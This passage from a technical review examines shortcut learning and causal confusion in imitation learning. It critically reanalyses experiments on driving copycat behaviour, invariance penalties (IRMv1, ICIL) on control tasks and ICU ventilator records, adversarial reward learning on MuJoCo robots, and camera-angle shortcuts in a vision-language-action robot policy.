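The previous action can also be the best evidence of what the driver intends. Suppose a driver is told to turn left, but the camera does not record the instruction. Halfway through the junction, the image alone does not show whether the driver is turning or going straight on, and both are equally common. The steering matches that of the previous frame 95% of the time, so a policy that copies the previous action is right that often. The other 5% of cases depend on instructions missing from the recording. If a penalty stops the policy from using the previous action, it has to guess and is right 50% of the time.

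Giving the adversary the current action would protect the policy if the steering never changed, since the current action would then completely reveal the previous one. With a 5% rate of change, copying reveals 0.29 bits, as it did at the traffic light, and reduces the prediction loss by 0.71 bits compared with guessing. If the objective measures both quantities in bits, a penalty weight above about 2.5 makes guessing preferable to copying. Applied strictly, Seo and colleagues' condition leaves nothing useful in the representation, because any trace of the previous action helps identify it in frames where the action changed. The current and previous actions have the same statistical relationship in both examples, but the observations explain the changes only at the traffic light, because they include the green light but not the spoken instruction.

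Seo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the observation history contains everything the expert used. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that when single observations are incomplete, the best controller has to use their history. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) adds that when the expert has private information, an imitator can at best infer it from history, but naive cloning from that history still fails. Its method assumes that unrecorded disturbances stop having an effect after a certain number of steps, and uses history older than that to separate their effect from the expert's reasons.

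*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared driving policies in CARLA by the number of episodes they completed. In dense traffic in the training town, cloning from one image completed 13.1 on average, and cloning from a history of images completed 34.1. A policy trained with Wen and colleagues' adversary completed 31.2, and it did worse than ordinary cloning with history in five of six settings. These results do not show that the adversary removed the drivers' intentions. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of adversarial training on images, and the policies received the navigation command as an input, which is a simple remedy for the unheard instruction.

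The paper's method trains a memory network to predict the change in action, $a_t-a_{t-1}$, and combines its features with the current image. It completed 52.0 episodes. Policies that used only the memory network completed none, because training it to predict changes had also removed necessary information about the scene.

Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying by replacing every image in each history with the current one, which made a moving car appear stationary. The policy trained with ordinary cloning switched from driving to stopping in 40.9% of cases, compared with 16.2% for the policy trained with their method.

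*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that recent diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, often rely too little, rather than too much, on the dependence between past and future actions. It reported that training them to predict past actions as well as future ones improved performance threefold across four real and six simulated tasks. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that predicting past actions does not always help, and that part of the success came from freezing an image encoder trained on short histories. A penalty on copying is therefore not a safe default for a new policy, which may already rely too little on its past actions.

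### One history, several destinations

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested driving policies in situations where the past does not determine the right action by changing the destinations in recorded traffic. They took 3,888 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of real driving data, kept the first second of each, and generated other goals the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight. This produced about 9,096 scenarios. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the policy's actions determined where the car was at the next step.

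The imitation planner was MTR, a trajectory predictor that proposes six paths. Other cars followed a standard rule-based driver model. The shares in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding.

| Scenarios and planner | Reached goal | Collided | Left road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goals, most likely path | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Altered set, most likely path | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
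| Altered set, path nearest the goal | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Altered set, imitation with reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The fall from 0.51 to 0.21 is weaker evidence of copying than it appears, because the planner in those two rows chose its most likely path without using the goal. If the altered set still contains the original goals, as its description implies, success on those alone would give a rate of about 0.22. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, so they add the version that selects the path nearest the goal. That version still failed in 69% of scenarios, although some failures may come from unfamiliar manoeuvres or a lack of suitable paths.

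Adding reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 0.50, but the combined rate of collisions and leaving the road also rose, from about 0.25 to 0.49. The added component received the goal as an input and a reward for reaching it, so the higher success rate does not show that the policy copied its previous action less. Zhou and colleagues did not test an invariance penalty or any of the penalties on the previous action.

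The benchmark also cannot distinguish a policy that has lost competence from one that pursues the wrong goal. It counts a car as "stuck" whenever the car misses its goal without colliding or leaving the road, so a car that stops at a junction is counted the same as one that drives safely to the destination in the original recording.

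## Control tasks and hospital records: the penalty added to behaviour cloning

The penalties on copying work only if the designer can name the nuisance beforehand. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, went back to comparing environments. They added IRMv1 to four imitation methods, including behaviour cloning, and compared the results with their own method, invariant causal imitation learning (ICIL), which uses an environment-classifier penalty instead. Every method learned from recordings alone, as it would have to in a hospital, where nobody can test a half-trained policy on patients.

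### IRMv1 with an imitation loss

The imitation version of IRMv1 replaces the classifier with a policy and the classification risk with an imitation risk:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\pi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\pi)\right\|^2\right]$$

For behaviour cloning with discrete actions, $R^e$ is the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid o)$ over the demonstrations from environment $e$. The network computes a score $f_b(o)$ for each possible action $b$ and converts the scores into probabilities, so $w$ multiplies the scores. The derivative at $w=1$ is then

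$$g_e=\mathbb{E}_e\left[\sum_b\pi(b\mid o)\,f_b(o)-f_a(o)\right]$$

The first term is the average score under the policy's own probabilities, and the second is the score of the demonstrator's action. The policy is too confident in that environment if $g_e$ is positive and not confident enough if $g_e$ is negative.

Suppose a policy decides whether to put a patient on a ventilator using a cue that is right 90% of the time in one hospital and 80% in another. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each hospital gives the cue's answer a probability of 85%, or a log-odds score of 1.73. The derivative is $1.73\times(0.85-0.90)=-0.087$ in the first hospital and $+0.087$ in the second. As with the coloured digits, the penalty is nonzero because no single level of confidence suits both hospitals.

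### A classifier in place of the gradient

ICIL splits each observation $o_t$ into two learned parts. One encoder, shared by all environments, produces a state representation $s_t$, which is meant to hold everything the demonstrator responded to. Each environment also has its own encoder, which produces a noise representation $\eta_t$ for the rest. The training loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\pi}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{mi}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}}$$

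- $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}$ is the behaviour-cloning loss of a policy that sees only $s_t$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ is the environment-classifier penalty. A classifier learns to tell from $s_t$ which environment an observation came from, while the encoder learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. With two environments, the most it can achieve is an even split between them, or 1 bit of uncertainty.
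- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ is the error in predicting the next observation from $s_t$, $\eta_t$ and the action.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mi}}$ is an estimate of the information that $s_t$ and $\eta_t$ share. It comes from another network, which learns to distinguish pairs taken from the same observation from shuffled pairs.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}}$ discourages the policy from drifting into unfamiliar situations. A separate model learns to give low values, called energies, to observations like the expert's. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts what would follow, and the loss is the energy of that prediction.

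A representation that was always zero would perfectly satisfy the environment classifier's penalty, and only the cloning loss rules it out. The dynamics term makes the two parts together retain what is needed to predict the next observation, and the information term penalises duplication between them. The energy term addresses the errors that gradually accumulate once a policy is acting.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) introduced the basic design of ICIL. It used the same classifier penalty in reinforcement learning, with a term for predicting rewards where ICIL has one for predicting the demonstrator's actions. It also included a small imitation test, in which an expert controlled a simulated running robot and a network learned to predict the expert's actions from images taken at two camera angles. When the angle was changed again, the error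 still grew, but more slowly with the penalty than without it.

For ICIL, Bica and colleagues assume that the recordings contain everything the demonstrator responded to, and that the demonstrator follows the same rule in every environment, so $p(a\mid s)$ is constant. IRM also relies on both assumptions, but ICIL requires the distribution of states, $p(s)$, to be the same in every environment, which IRM does not. The training environments must differ in the noise and in nothing else.

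### Copied state variables

Three of the four control tasks were Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander. The demonstrators were agents trained on each task by reinforcement learning. To make the environments, Bica and colleagues multiplied the last three state variables by a factor and added the results to the observation as extra variables. In CartPole, the last three state variables were the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. The factor was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and drawn at random between −1 and 1 in the test. The observation also included the original variables and an identifier for the environment.

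In the fourth task, the Atari game BeamRider, the training images were rotated 10 degrees to the left or right, and the test images were upright. This change in appearance lies between the two training conditions, and the rotation does not predict any action.

ICIL consistently earned higher returns in the test environments than the other methods. The experiments used 1 to 20 demonstrations from each training environment, with ten repetitions. Adding IRMv1 to the existing methods generally did not improve them and made training less stable. In CartPole, behaviour cloning did well in a training environment but badly in the test environment, so it had learned to use the copies. The environment-classifier penalty contributed more to performance on CartPole than any of ICIL's other terms.

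Too few environments might seem to explain IRMv1's failure, because there were two environments and three spurious variables, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem asks for more environments than spurious features. But a short calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that the correct action equals a state variable $z$, and the copy is $c=k_e z$, with $k_e$ equal to 1 or 2. A linear policy $\alpha z+\gamma c$ fits both environments exactly only if

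$$\alpha+\gamma=1\quad\text{and}\quad\alpha+2\gamma=1$$

The only solution is $\gamma=0$. Two environments are therefore enough for a linear policy, and ordinary training would find the right rule without a penalty, given enough data. The two factors suffice because they make the copy vary. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), which adapts IRM to data without labels, gives an example without such variation, in which the blue channel of coloured digits is zero in every training environment. A model therefore cannot learn from those environments to ignore blue.

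Unlike the linear policy, a neural network can learn a rule that depends on the identifier, using $c$ in the first environment and $c/2$ in the second. This rule reproduces the demonstrator's action perfectly in both, so with a consistent demonstrator the network's loss can approach zero, and IRMv1 has almost nothing to penalise. In the test, where the factor is negative half the time, the same rule often pushes the cart in the wrong direction. The classifier penalty does not depend on the policy's errors. The copies vary twice as widely in the second environment as in the first, so a representation that contains them unchanged lets the classifier identify the environment, however well the policy fits. An encoder could still avoid this penalty by using the identifier to divide out the factor and then discarding the identifier. Reading $z$ directly is simpler, which may be why ICIL did well.

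The design also does little to make ordinary training rely on the copies, because $z$ is equally accurate. In the reinforcement-learning experiment that inspired it, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the original variables to make the copies more informative, much as label noise makes colour a better predictor than shape in Coloured MNIST. Bica and colleagues do not describe adding noise. With the noise, and with a factor of 3 in the test, the classifier method still lost less performance than IRM. In a separate experiment on predicting how a simulated robot moves, Zhang and colleagues found IRM "very brittle to tune in practice". Tuning may also explain the Gym results, because Bica and colleagues kept each imitation method's other settings when they added IRMv1, and they report neither a penalty weight nor a schedule for it, although the result on Coloured MNIST depended on both.

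In a later comparison with more environments, the classifier penalty was not the best method. Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, used demonstrations from five environments, with three spurious variables, noise on the original variables and no identifier. Their agents could also practise in the simulator. They report that their own method, which uses no environment labels, did better than the classifier penalty on three simulated robots and BeamRider. It also separates state from noise, but then searches for small changes to the noise part that would most alter the state part, and trains the encoder to resist them. They did not test IRMv1, and they acknowledge that their method also relies on the causal features staying invariant.

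### Predicting ventilator use

For a test on real demonstrations, Bica and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The task was to predict from hourly measurements whether the clinician had the patient on a mechanical ventilator. They formed two training environments and one test environment, each with 2,000 patients. They then added artificial cues that matched the clinician's action 10% of the time in the first training environment, 20% in the second and 80% in the test. A cue that matches 10% of the time is a good predictor when reversed, so this is Coloured MNIST with the signs of the correlations changed. The real-life counterpart would be an irrelevant condition that happens to accompany a treatment at some hospitals.

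The table gives accuracy in the test environment and the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the policy scores a random case with ventilation higher than a random case without it. ValueDICE matches the distribution of the expert's observations and actions, RCAL adds a penalty based on implied rewards, and EDM learns a model of the expert's states along with the policy.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with IRMv1 (%) | AUC | AUC with IRMv1 |
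|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 78.3 | 79.1 | 0.762 | 0.767 |
| RCAL | 79.0 | 78.9 | 0.771 | 0.766 |
| ValueDICE | 79.4 | 76.6 | 0.784 | 0.730 |
| EDM | 78.6 | 78.1 | 0.741 | 0.717 |
| ICIL | 85.5 | – | 0.856 | – |

IRMv1 improved cloning by 0.8 points, which is more than the variation between runs but of little practical value. It made the other three methods worse, ValueDICE most of all. ValueDICE already trains two networks against each other, and the extra gradient penalty may have upset the balance between them.

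The experiment used 20 cues and two environments, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues' count would require at least 21 environments. However, their failure case needs cues whose changes in reliability offset one another, like those of colour and background. The 20 ventilator cues all have the same reliability, 10% in one environment and 20% in the other. The reliability of a weighted sum of them changes between the environments unless the weights cancel out, in which case the sum does not predict the action on average. For linear combinations, the 20 cues therefore behave like one, and two environments should be enough to expose them.

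Having so many cues causes a different problem. If each one departs from the pattern independently, a policy that does the opposite of the majority of cues agrees with the clinician more than 99.7% of the time in both training environments. Its loss and IRMv1 penalty are then both close to zero, but it would be wrong more than 99% of the time in the test.

Yet cloning's test score of 78.3% is hard to reconcile with this design, since a policy that used only one cue would have scored 20%. Either cloning gave the cues very little weight, or they were less informative than the description suggests. If, for instance, each cue copied the action with the stated probability and was otherwise set by a coin toss, it would agree with the action 55%, 60% and 90% of the time, and relying on it would help in the test. The table alone is therefore not enough to show that ICIL's seven-point advantage came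 from removing a shortcut. The dynamics and energy terms may account for part of it. A test on the same patients without the cues, like the one on greyscale digits, would help to separate these explanations.

It is also unclear how far the classifier penalty could have removed such cues. If half the cases involve ventilation, a single cue is on half the time in both environments, so it doesn't reveal the environment. Several cues together do, because any two of them agree 82% of the time in the first environment and 68% in the second. A classifier that counts how many of the 20 cues differ from the majority could identify the environment about 74% of the time. But the encoder could satisfy the penalty by keeping only the majority value, which is on equally often in both environments and would mislead the policy in the test. The information term may discourage this, since $\eta_t$ also has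 to describe the cues. But a cue that tracks the action necessarily shares information with whatever determined the action, so the term also penalises the correct separation, with the patient's condition in $s_t$ and the cues in $\eta_t$.

The records probably contain natural shortcuts as well. Each observation covers the last four hours, and the measurements may reveal that the patient was already on a ventilator. This is the copycat problem again. Neither penalty would detect it, since it would be much the same in all three environments. The score would not detect it either, because it only compares the policy's answers with the clinician's, and the policy never acts.

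### Hospitals with sicker patients

In both experiments, states had the same distribution in every environment, because the experimenters created the environments by adding noise to data from a common source. Data from real hospitals would often violate this condition. Suppose 20% of cases are severe at one hospital and 60% at another of the same size, and clinicians at both ventilate 90% of severe cases and 10% of the others. Severity then has the same relation to ventilation at both hospitals, so IRMv1 does not penalise a policy for using it.

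The classifier penalty discourages the representation from encoding severity, because severity helps the classifier predict the source: 75% of severe cases come from the second hospital. Removing severity from the representation would raise the classifier's average uncertainty from 0.88 bits to the maximum of 1. It would also increase the cloning loss by 0.51 bits, and the policy could then do no better than never ventilating, which is right 58% of the time instead of 90%.

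The encoder makes this trade only if the penalty weight is high enough. ICIL weights its terms equally, so it would keep severity here, because discarding it would gain 0.12 bits and lose 0.51. Above a weight of about 4, discarding severity scores better. This threshold falls as the hospitals become more different. If severe cases made up 10% of one hospital's patients and 90% of the other's, the threshold would be 1, the weight that ICIL uses. A designer who increases the weight to remove a persistent shortcut may therefore remove severity, the most important clinical variable, before the shortcut.

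Wang and Veitch anticipated the problem. Under their classification of causal structures, matching distributions is the wrong requirement for their example of predicting disease at different hospitals.

### Demonstrators who disagree

IRMv1 has the opposite weakness. Let two demonstrators see the same distribution of states $z$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the first responds with the action $z$ and the second with $0.5z$. They might be two drivers who steer back to the centre of the lane, one more sharply than the other. A policy with slope $\theta$ has

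$$R^e=(\theta-\beta_e)^2,\qquad \left.\frac{\partial R^e(w\theta)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}=2\theta(\theta-\beta_e)$$

where $\beta_e$ is the demonstrator's slope. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data settles on 0.75, a reasonable compromise. The derivatives there are −0.375 and +0.375, so the penalty is positive. No slope matches both drivers, and the penalty is zero only at $\theta=0$, where the policy ignores its position in the lane. With $\lambda=10$, the best slope is already down to about 0.03.

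This happens because IRMv1 penalises a state that two people respond to differently just as it penalises a cue whose reliability varies, since the best use of either input depends on the environment. The classifier penalty does not penalise $z$, because its distribution is the same for both drivers. V-REx does not penalise the compromise at 0.75, because the risk there is 0.0625 for each driver. The table compares IRMv1 and the classifier penalty on the two intended features and on a cue.

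| Input | Distribution across environments | Relation to the action | IRMv1 | Environment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, at hospitals with different patients | Differs | Same | No charge | Charges |
| Lane position, with drivers who steer differently | Same | Differs | Charges | No charge |
| One cue, right 90% and 80% of the time, both actions equally common | Same | Differs | Charges | No charge |

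Using both penalties would not help, since they would penalise both intended features. Recording which demonstrator produced each action would let a policy fit both drivers, but someone would have to decide which one it should imitate when it drives.

Road data can easily contain both difficulties, because traffic differs between sites and habits differ between drivers. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar design to driving with MIRIL, the system they describe in *Multi-Task Invariant Representation Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. It learns a representation from demonstrations in several scenarios and passes it to branches that choose the action, predict the car's surroundings, enforce invariance and model how the scene changes. They report that the system generalises considerably better. Learning to perceive the surroundings could improve driving in new places even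 without the invariance branch, so the overall gain does not by itself show that the penalty removed a shortcut.

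## Simulated locomotion: penalising the inferred reward

In the ventilator and CartPole experiments, the penalties acted on the policy or its representation. Other imitation methods first infer the demonstrator's goal as a reward function, which scores states and actions, and then train a policy to maximise it. Any shortcut in the inferred reward becomes part of the policy's objective. Two papers from ETH Zürich apply IRMv1 when inferring the reward, mostly for simulated robots that learn to walk or run.

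### A classifier that supplies the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the basic method, GAIL. It repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, which records its states and actions.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these records from the expert's.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, using the discriminator's output as the reward.

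If $D(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert, the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

and a common choice of reward is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is high when the learner's behaviour looks like the expert's.

Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward for later use. Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a structure from which one can extract a reward:

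$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $g$ is the reward estimate, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. The terms in $h$ largely cancel along a trajectory, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

Restricting $g$ to states helps when the physics changes. A reward for pressing the left pedal at a red light produces correct braking in the training car but would reward accelerating in a car with the pedals swapped. A reward for standing still at a red light works in both. Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward transfers to any dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state and the training dynamics meet a technical condition. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates that condition using the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities.

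### How a shortcut becomes an objective

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a block. The expert succeeds in 90% of episodes, and the learner succeeds in 10% early in training and 80% later. With equal numbers of episodes from each, the probability that a lifted block came from the expert is 90% at first but only 53% later. The reward for success exceeds the reward for failure by 2.2 early on and by 0.35 later. If the expert's gripper was darker in every recording, colour still identifies the expert perfectly, so colour becomes relatively more useful to the discriminator as the learner improves. The learner cannot change its gripper's colour, so its reward stays low whatever it does.

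The effect is different when the learner can control the cue. For example, if the expert always rested the arm at the left edge of the table before starting, the discriminator rewards resting there, and the policy copies the habit along with the task.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found such shortcuts in simulated block lifting with 100 human demonstrations. When they added two irrelevant blocks, the discriminator memorised the starting positions in the demonstrations. It classified new expert demonstrations as the learner's, and an improved version of GAIL scored about 30 out of 200. Starting the learner's training episodes from the recorded positions made the cue useless and raised performance considerably.

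To counter the shortcuts, Żołna and colleagues trained the discriminator so that it could not tell the first few frames of expert episodes from those of learner episodes, before either had begun the task. This raised the score to about 180. They also tried features that an auxiliary classifier could not assign to a domain, an approach similar to the environment-classifier penalty, but these did not adequately prevent the shortcuts.

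The reward formula can also create an objective that no demonstrator had. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner returns once from state 2 to state 1 before finishing. The best discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a reward of 0.69, the step to the goal 1.10 and the step back 0. Ignoring discounting, the direct route earns 1.79 and the detour 2.48. Since this reward is never negative, it favours longer episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that good performance is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right, because an agent can do well on many tasks just by staying alive.

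### IRMv1 on the discriminator

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, add the IRMv1 penalty to the discriminator's loss. The risk in each environment is the discriminator's loss in distinguishing the expert from the learner, and $w$ multiplies the discriminator's score before the score is converted to a probability. The policy is not penalised directly, as the cloned policies were in the hospital experiment.

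Ovinnikov and Buhmann assume that the discriminator's data come from different environments. They say this assumption can be met if the demonstrations come from several experts, or if the learner's data come from successive versions of its policy. The second case applies to soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that stores and reuses earlier rollouts.

Treating each expert as a separate environment gives the penalty a plausible target. If each expert takes a different detour to the same destination, being on a particular detour indicates expert behaviour in only one environment, while reaching the destination indicates it in all of them.

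Earlier rollouts are harder to justify as environments because they differ as a result of the learner getting better at the task. In the block-lifting example, the probability that a lifted block came from the expert falls from 90% to 53% as the policy improves, so the intended feature looks unstable. Gripper colour identifies the expert perfectly throughout, so it incurs no penalty. The penalty may therefore discourage the discriminator from recognising success.

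Ovinnikov and Buhmann also say that IRMv1 does not need environments to be specified explicitly. But if the penalty is computed on pooled data, equal and opposite derivatives cancel and the penalty is zero, as would happen with the colour predictor's −0.14 and +0.14 on the digits. A pooled penalty can only correct a discriminator that is too confident or too cautious overall, which may help training but does not test for invariance.

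### Better scores without a change of setting

The first experiment was a two-dimensional navigation task. Ten expert trajectories led to a target through an intermediate goal that varied between experts. The true reward depended on the distance to the target, so scores closer to zero are better. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried four penalty weights and four settings for the number of discriminator updates per round. The table gives scores in thousands, and the expert averaged −23.7 on this scale.

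| Discriminator updates | GAIL, no penalty | GAIL, range with penalty | AIRL, no penalty | AIRL, range with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −26.7 | −25.7 to −22.8 | −30.0 | −34.7 to −30.0 |
| 2 | −22.3 | −32.4 to −27.2 | −34.2 | −45.4 to −30.9 |
| 5 | −30.3 | −33.1 to −25.3 | −42.3 | −43.3 to −33.7 |
| 10 | −33.0 | −36.2 to −29.4 | −35.2 | −40.8 to −30.7 |

They describe "a consistent positive effect", but the penalised version scored higher in only 16 of the 32 comparisons. The best score in the experiment came from unpenalised GAIL with two updates. The best of the four penalty weights beat no penalty in seven of the eight settings, but even if the penalty had no effect, the best of four would win about 6.4 of the eight on average.

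The results on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, were more favourable. Each method learned from ten expert trajectories. The table shows how policies trained by soft actor-critic scored under the true reward, with the reported spreads.

| Robot | GAIL | GAIL with IRMv1 | AIRL | AIRL with IRMv1 | Expert's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2163 ± 1835 | 4291 ± 1243 | 361 ± 219 | 2010 ± 2171 | 4304 |
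| HalfCheetah | 942 ± 383 | 2353 ± 733 | 2667 ± 516 | 3450 ± 1466 | 9019 |
| Hopper | 3080 ± 951 | 3316 ± 956 | 3581 ± 39 | 3771 ± 61 | 1710 |
| Walker2d | 3128 ± 1453 | 3705 ± 1069 | 2356 ± 646 | 4213 ± 59 | 3985 |

The penalty raised the average score in all eight comparisons, and in another eight that used PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's rollouts. The spreads are wide. GAIL's score on Ant nearly doubled, but the ranges with and without the penalty overlap, and AIRL's penalised score on Ant has a spread larger than its mean. With PPO, every score on Ant was below 100, so no version learned to run properly.

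The gains with PPO are puzzling, because PPO keeps no earlier rollouts and Ovinnikov and Buhmann do not say that the locomotion demonstrations came from different experts. If the demonstrations came from one expert, neither source of environments was present, and the penalty may have helped by restraining an overconfident discriminator, which they describe as a common problem in adversarial training. They also compared IRMv1 with another gradient penalty that does not use environments. IRMv1 usually scored higher, but on HalfCheetah with PPO the other penalty raised GAIL's score to 4118, compared with 2788 for IRMv1.

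Neither experiment tested the policies in a changed setting or planted a cue that later became misleading, so the scores measure how well training worked under the original conditions. They are weak evidence about the learned goal, as Hopper shows. Even without a penalty, both methods scored well above the expert on that task, so their policies were not simply reproducing its behaviour.

### Retraining on the learned reward

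In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) tested whether a penalised reward remains useful when the physics changes. They assume that the experts have different preferences but all perform the same task nearly optimally, so what makes a transition good for that task should be the same for every expert.

For small problems they derive a simple form of the penalty. The reward is a weighted sum of learned features $\varphi$, and the penalty for expert $e$ is

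$$\left\|\mathbb{E}_{e}[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi]\right\|^2$$

the squared difference between the features' averages in that expert's demonstrations and the averages that the reward model predicts. Suppose that three groups of experts take different routes to one goal. A feature marking the first route averages 1 in the first group and 0 in the others. The best single prediction, one third, still leaves a total penalty of 0.67. A feature marking arrival at the goal averages 1 in every group, so the penalty on it can be zero.

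Ovinnikov and colleagues tried this on a grid with three routes from the bottom left to the top right corner, one of which had many more demonstrations than the others. Without the penalty, the recovered reward overfitted the recorded paths. With it, the reward reflected all three routes. In a second grid, where every expert moved right by a different path, the penalised reward increased towards the goal. These comparisons rely on looking at maps of the reward. They suggest that such rewards would be easier to use after someone adds obstacles, but they did not test this.

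In the robot experiments, each method learned a reward, which was then used to train a new policy from scratch in a simulator with altered body mass, joint range, motor range or friction. The table gives the true scores of policies trained on AIRL rewards after changes to body mass. The smoothness penalty limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input and does not use environments.

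| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1049 | 1194 ± 1583 | 1880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3388 ± 1586 | 4163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3383 ± 234 | 3335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 2046 ± 461 | 4389 ± 727 | 4478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4452 ± 1759 | 1789 ± 1643 | 5108 ± 119 |

Across three reward-learning methods, five robots and four kinds of change, the invariance penalty scored higher than no penalty in 58 of 60 comparisons and higher than the smoothness penalty in 57. This is much stronger evidence than the navigation results. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty weights separately for each robot and do not describe a separate test for choosing them. On Ant, picking the best of twelve equally good settings would raise the score by roughly 700 points by chance, about half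 the observed gain over no penalty.

It is less clear that the penalty worked by removing spurious features. The demonstrations came from trained policies with random noise added to some of their actions, so the experts differed in noise, not preference. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, smoothness alone did about as well. The unpenalised Walker2d reward scored close to zero under all four changes, which suggests that it could not train a new policy whatever the physics. A new policy begins with clumsy movements, which a discriminator fitted mainly to competent ones may score poorly.

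When Ovinnikov and colleagues compared the policies trained alongside the discriminator, without a change in physics, they found no significant effect of the penalty. This fits the idea that invariance matters mainly under a shift, but casts doubt on the large gains the earlier paper reported in 2023. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) also reports better transfer to changed physics on four MuJoCo tasks, using a discriminator whose input representation contains as little information about the dynamics as possible.

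### Is a reward closer to the goal?

A learned reward makes part of the goal explicit. Researchers can plot it on a small grid or use it to train a new policy under altered conditions. Retraining helps distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal. When a cloned policy fails on a heavier robot, it may be unable to balance, or it may have learned the wrong goal. A policy retrained on the learned reward has a chance to relearn how to balance, so if it becomes skilled at the wrong task, the reward is the likely cause.

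This advantage requires a simulator and brings a new risk. A cloned policy uses a shortcut when the cue appears, but training a policy to maximise a flawed reward pushes it towards situations where the flaw increases the reward. These may be far from the training data, where a low invariance penalty provides no guarantee. Even an agent trained on a correct reward can misgeneralise its goal.

The two papers leave the main question open. Their experiments changed the physics but not the relation between a cue and the task. They also report only the true score, which can be low both for a robot that falls over and for one that runs skilfully in the wrong direction.

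### Experts with different goals

The method of Ovinnikov and colleagues infers a reward from what the experts have in common, so the experts must share a goal. Suppose one courier always drives to A and another to B, and both avoid collisions. A feature for arriving at A averages 1 for the first courier and 0 for the second, which leaves a penalty of at least 0.5. A feature for avoiding collisions averages 1 for both and incurs no penalty. A strong penalty therefore removes the destinations from the reward and keeps collision avoidance. The resulting policy may drive safely without delivering anything. Ordinary training on pooled data would favour whichever destination had more demonstrations.

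The demonstrations do not show which differences are preferences and which are goals. In the grid experiment, the routes counted as preferences because the experimenters designed the task that way. If only one driver in ten slows down near a school, the penalty treats slowing down as a personal habit, although it may be the behaviour a designer most wants to keep.

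## A robot arm with two cameras: fragmented demonstration data

The couriers' recordings didn't state their destinations, but many recent robot policies receive the goal as a written instruction alongside the camera image. These policies are called vision-language-action models (VLAs) because they add robot actions to a pretrained model of images and text. The instruction identifies the intended task, but the policy must learn during training to use it. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that a policy can easily learn to choose its task from the camera angle instead.

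### Swapping the cameras

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a VLA pretrained on large robot datasets, with 40 demonstrations on a robot arm. Two cameras viewed the table from different positions. In 20 demonstrations the instruction was to put a tissue bag on a plate, and the policy received images from the left camera only. In the other 20 the instruction named a snack bag, and the images came from the right camera only. Both bags were on the table throughout. In the test, each instruction came with images from the other camera, and the policy often picked the bag paired with that camera in training instead of the bag named in the instruction.

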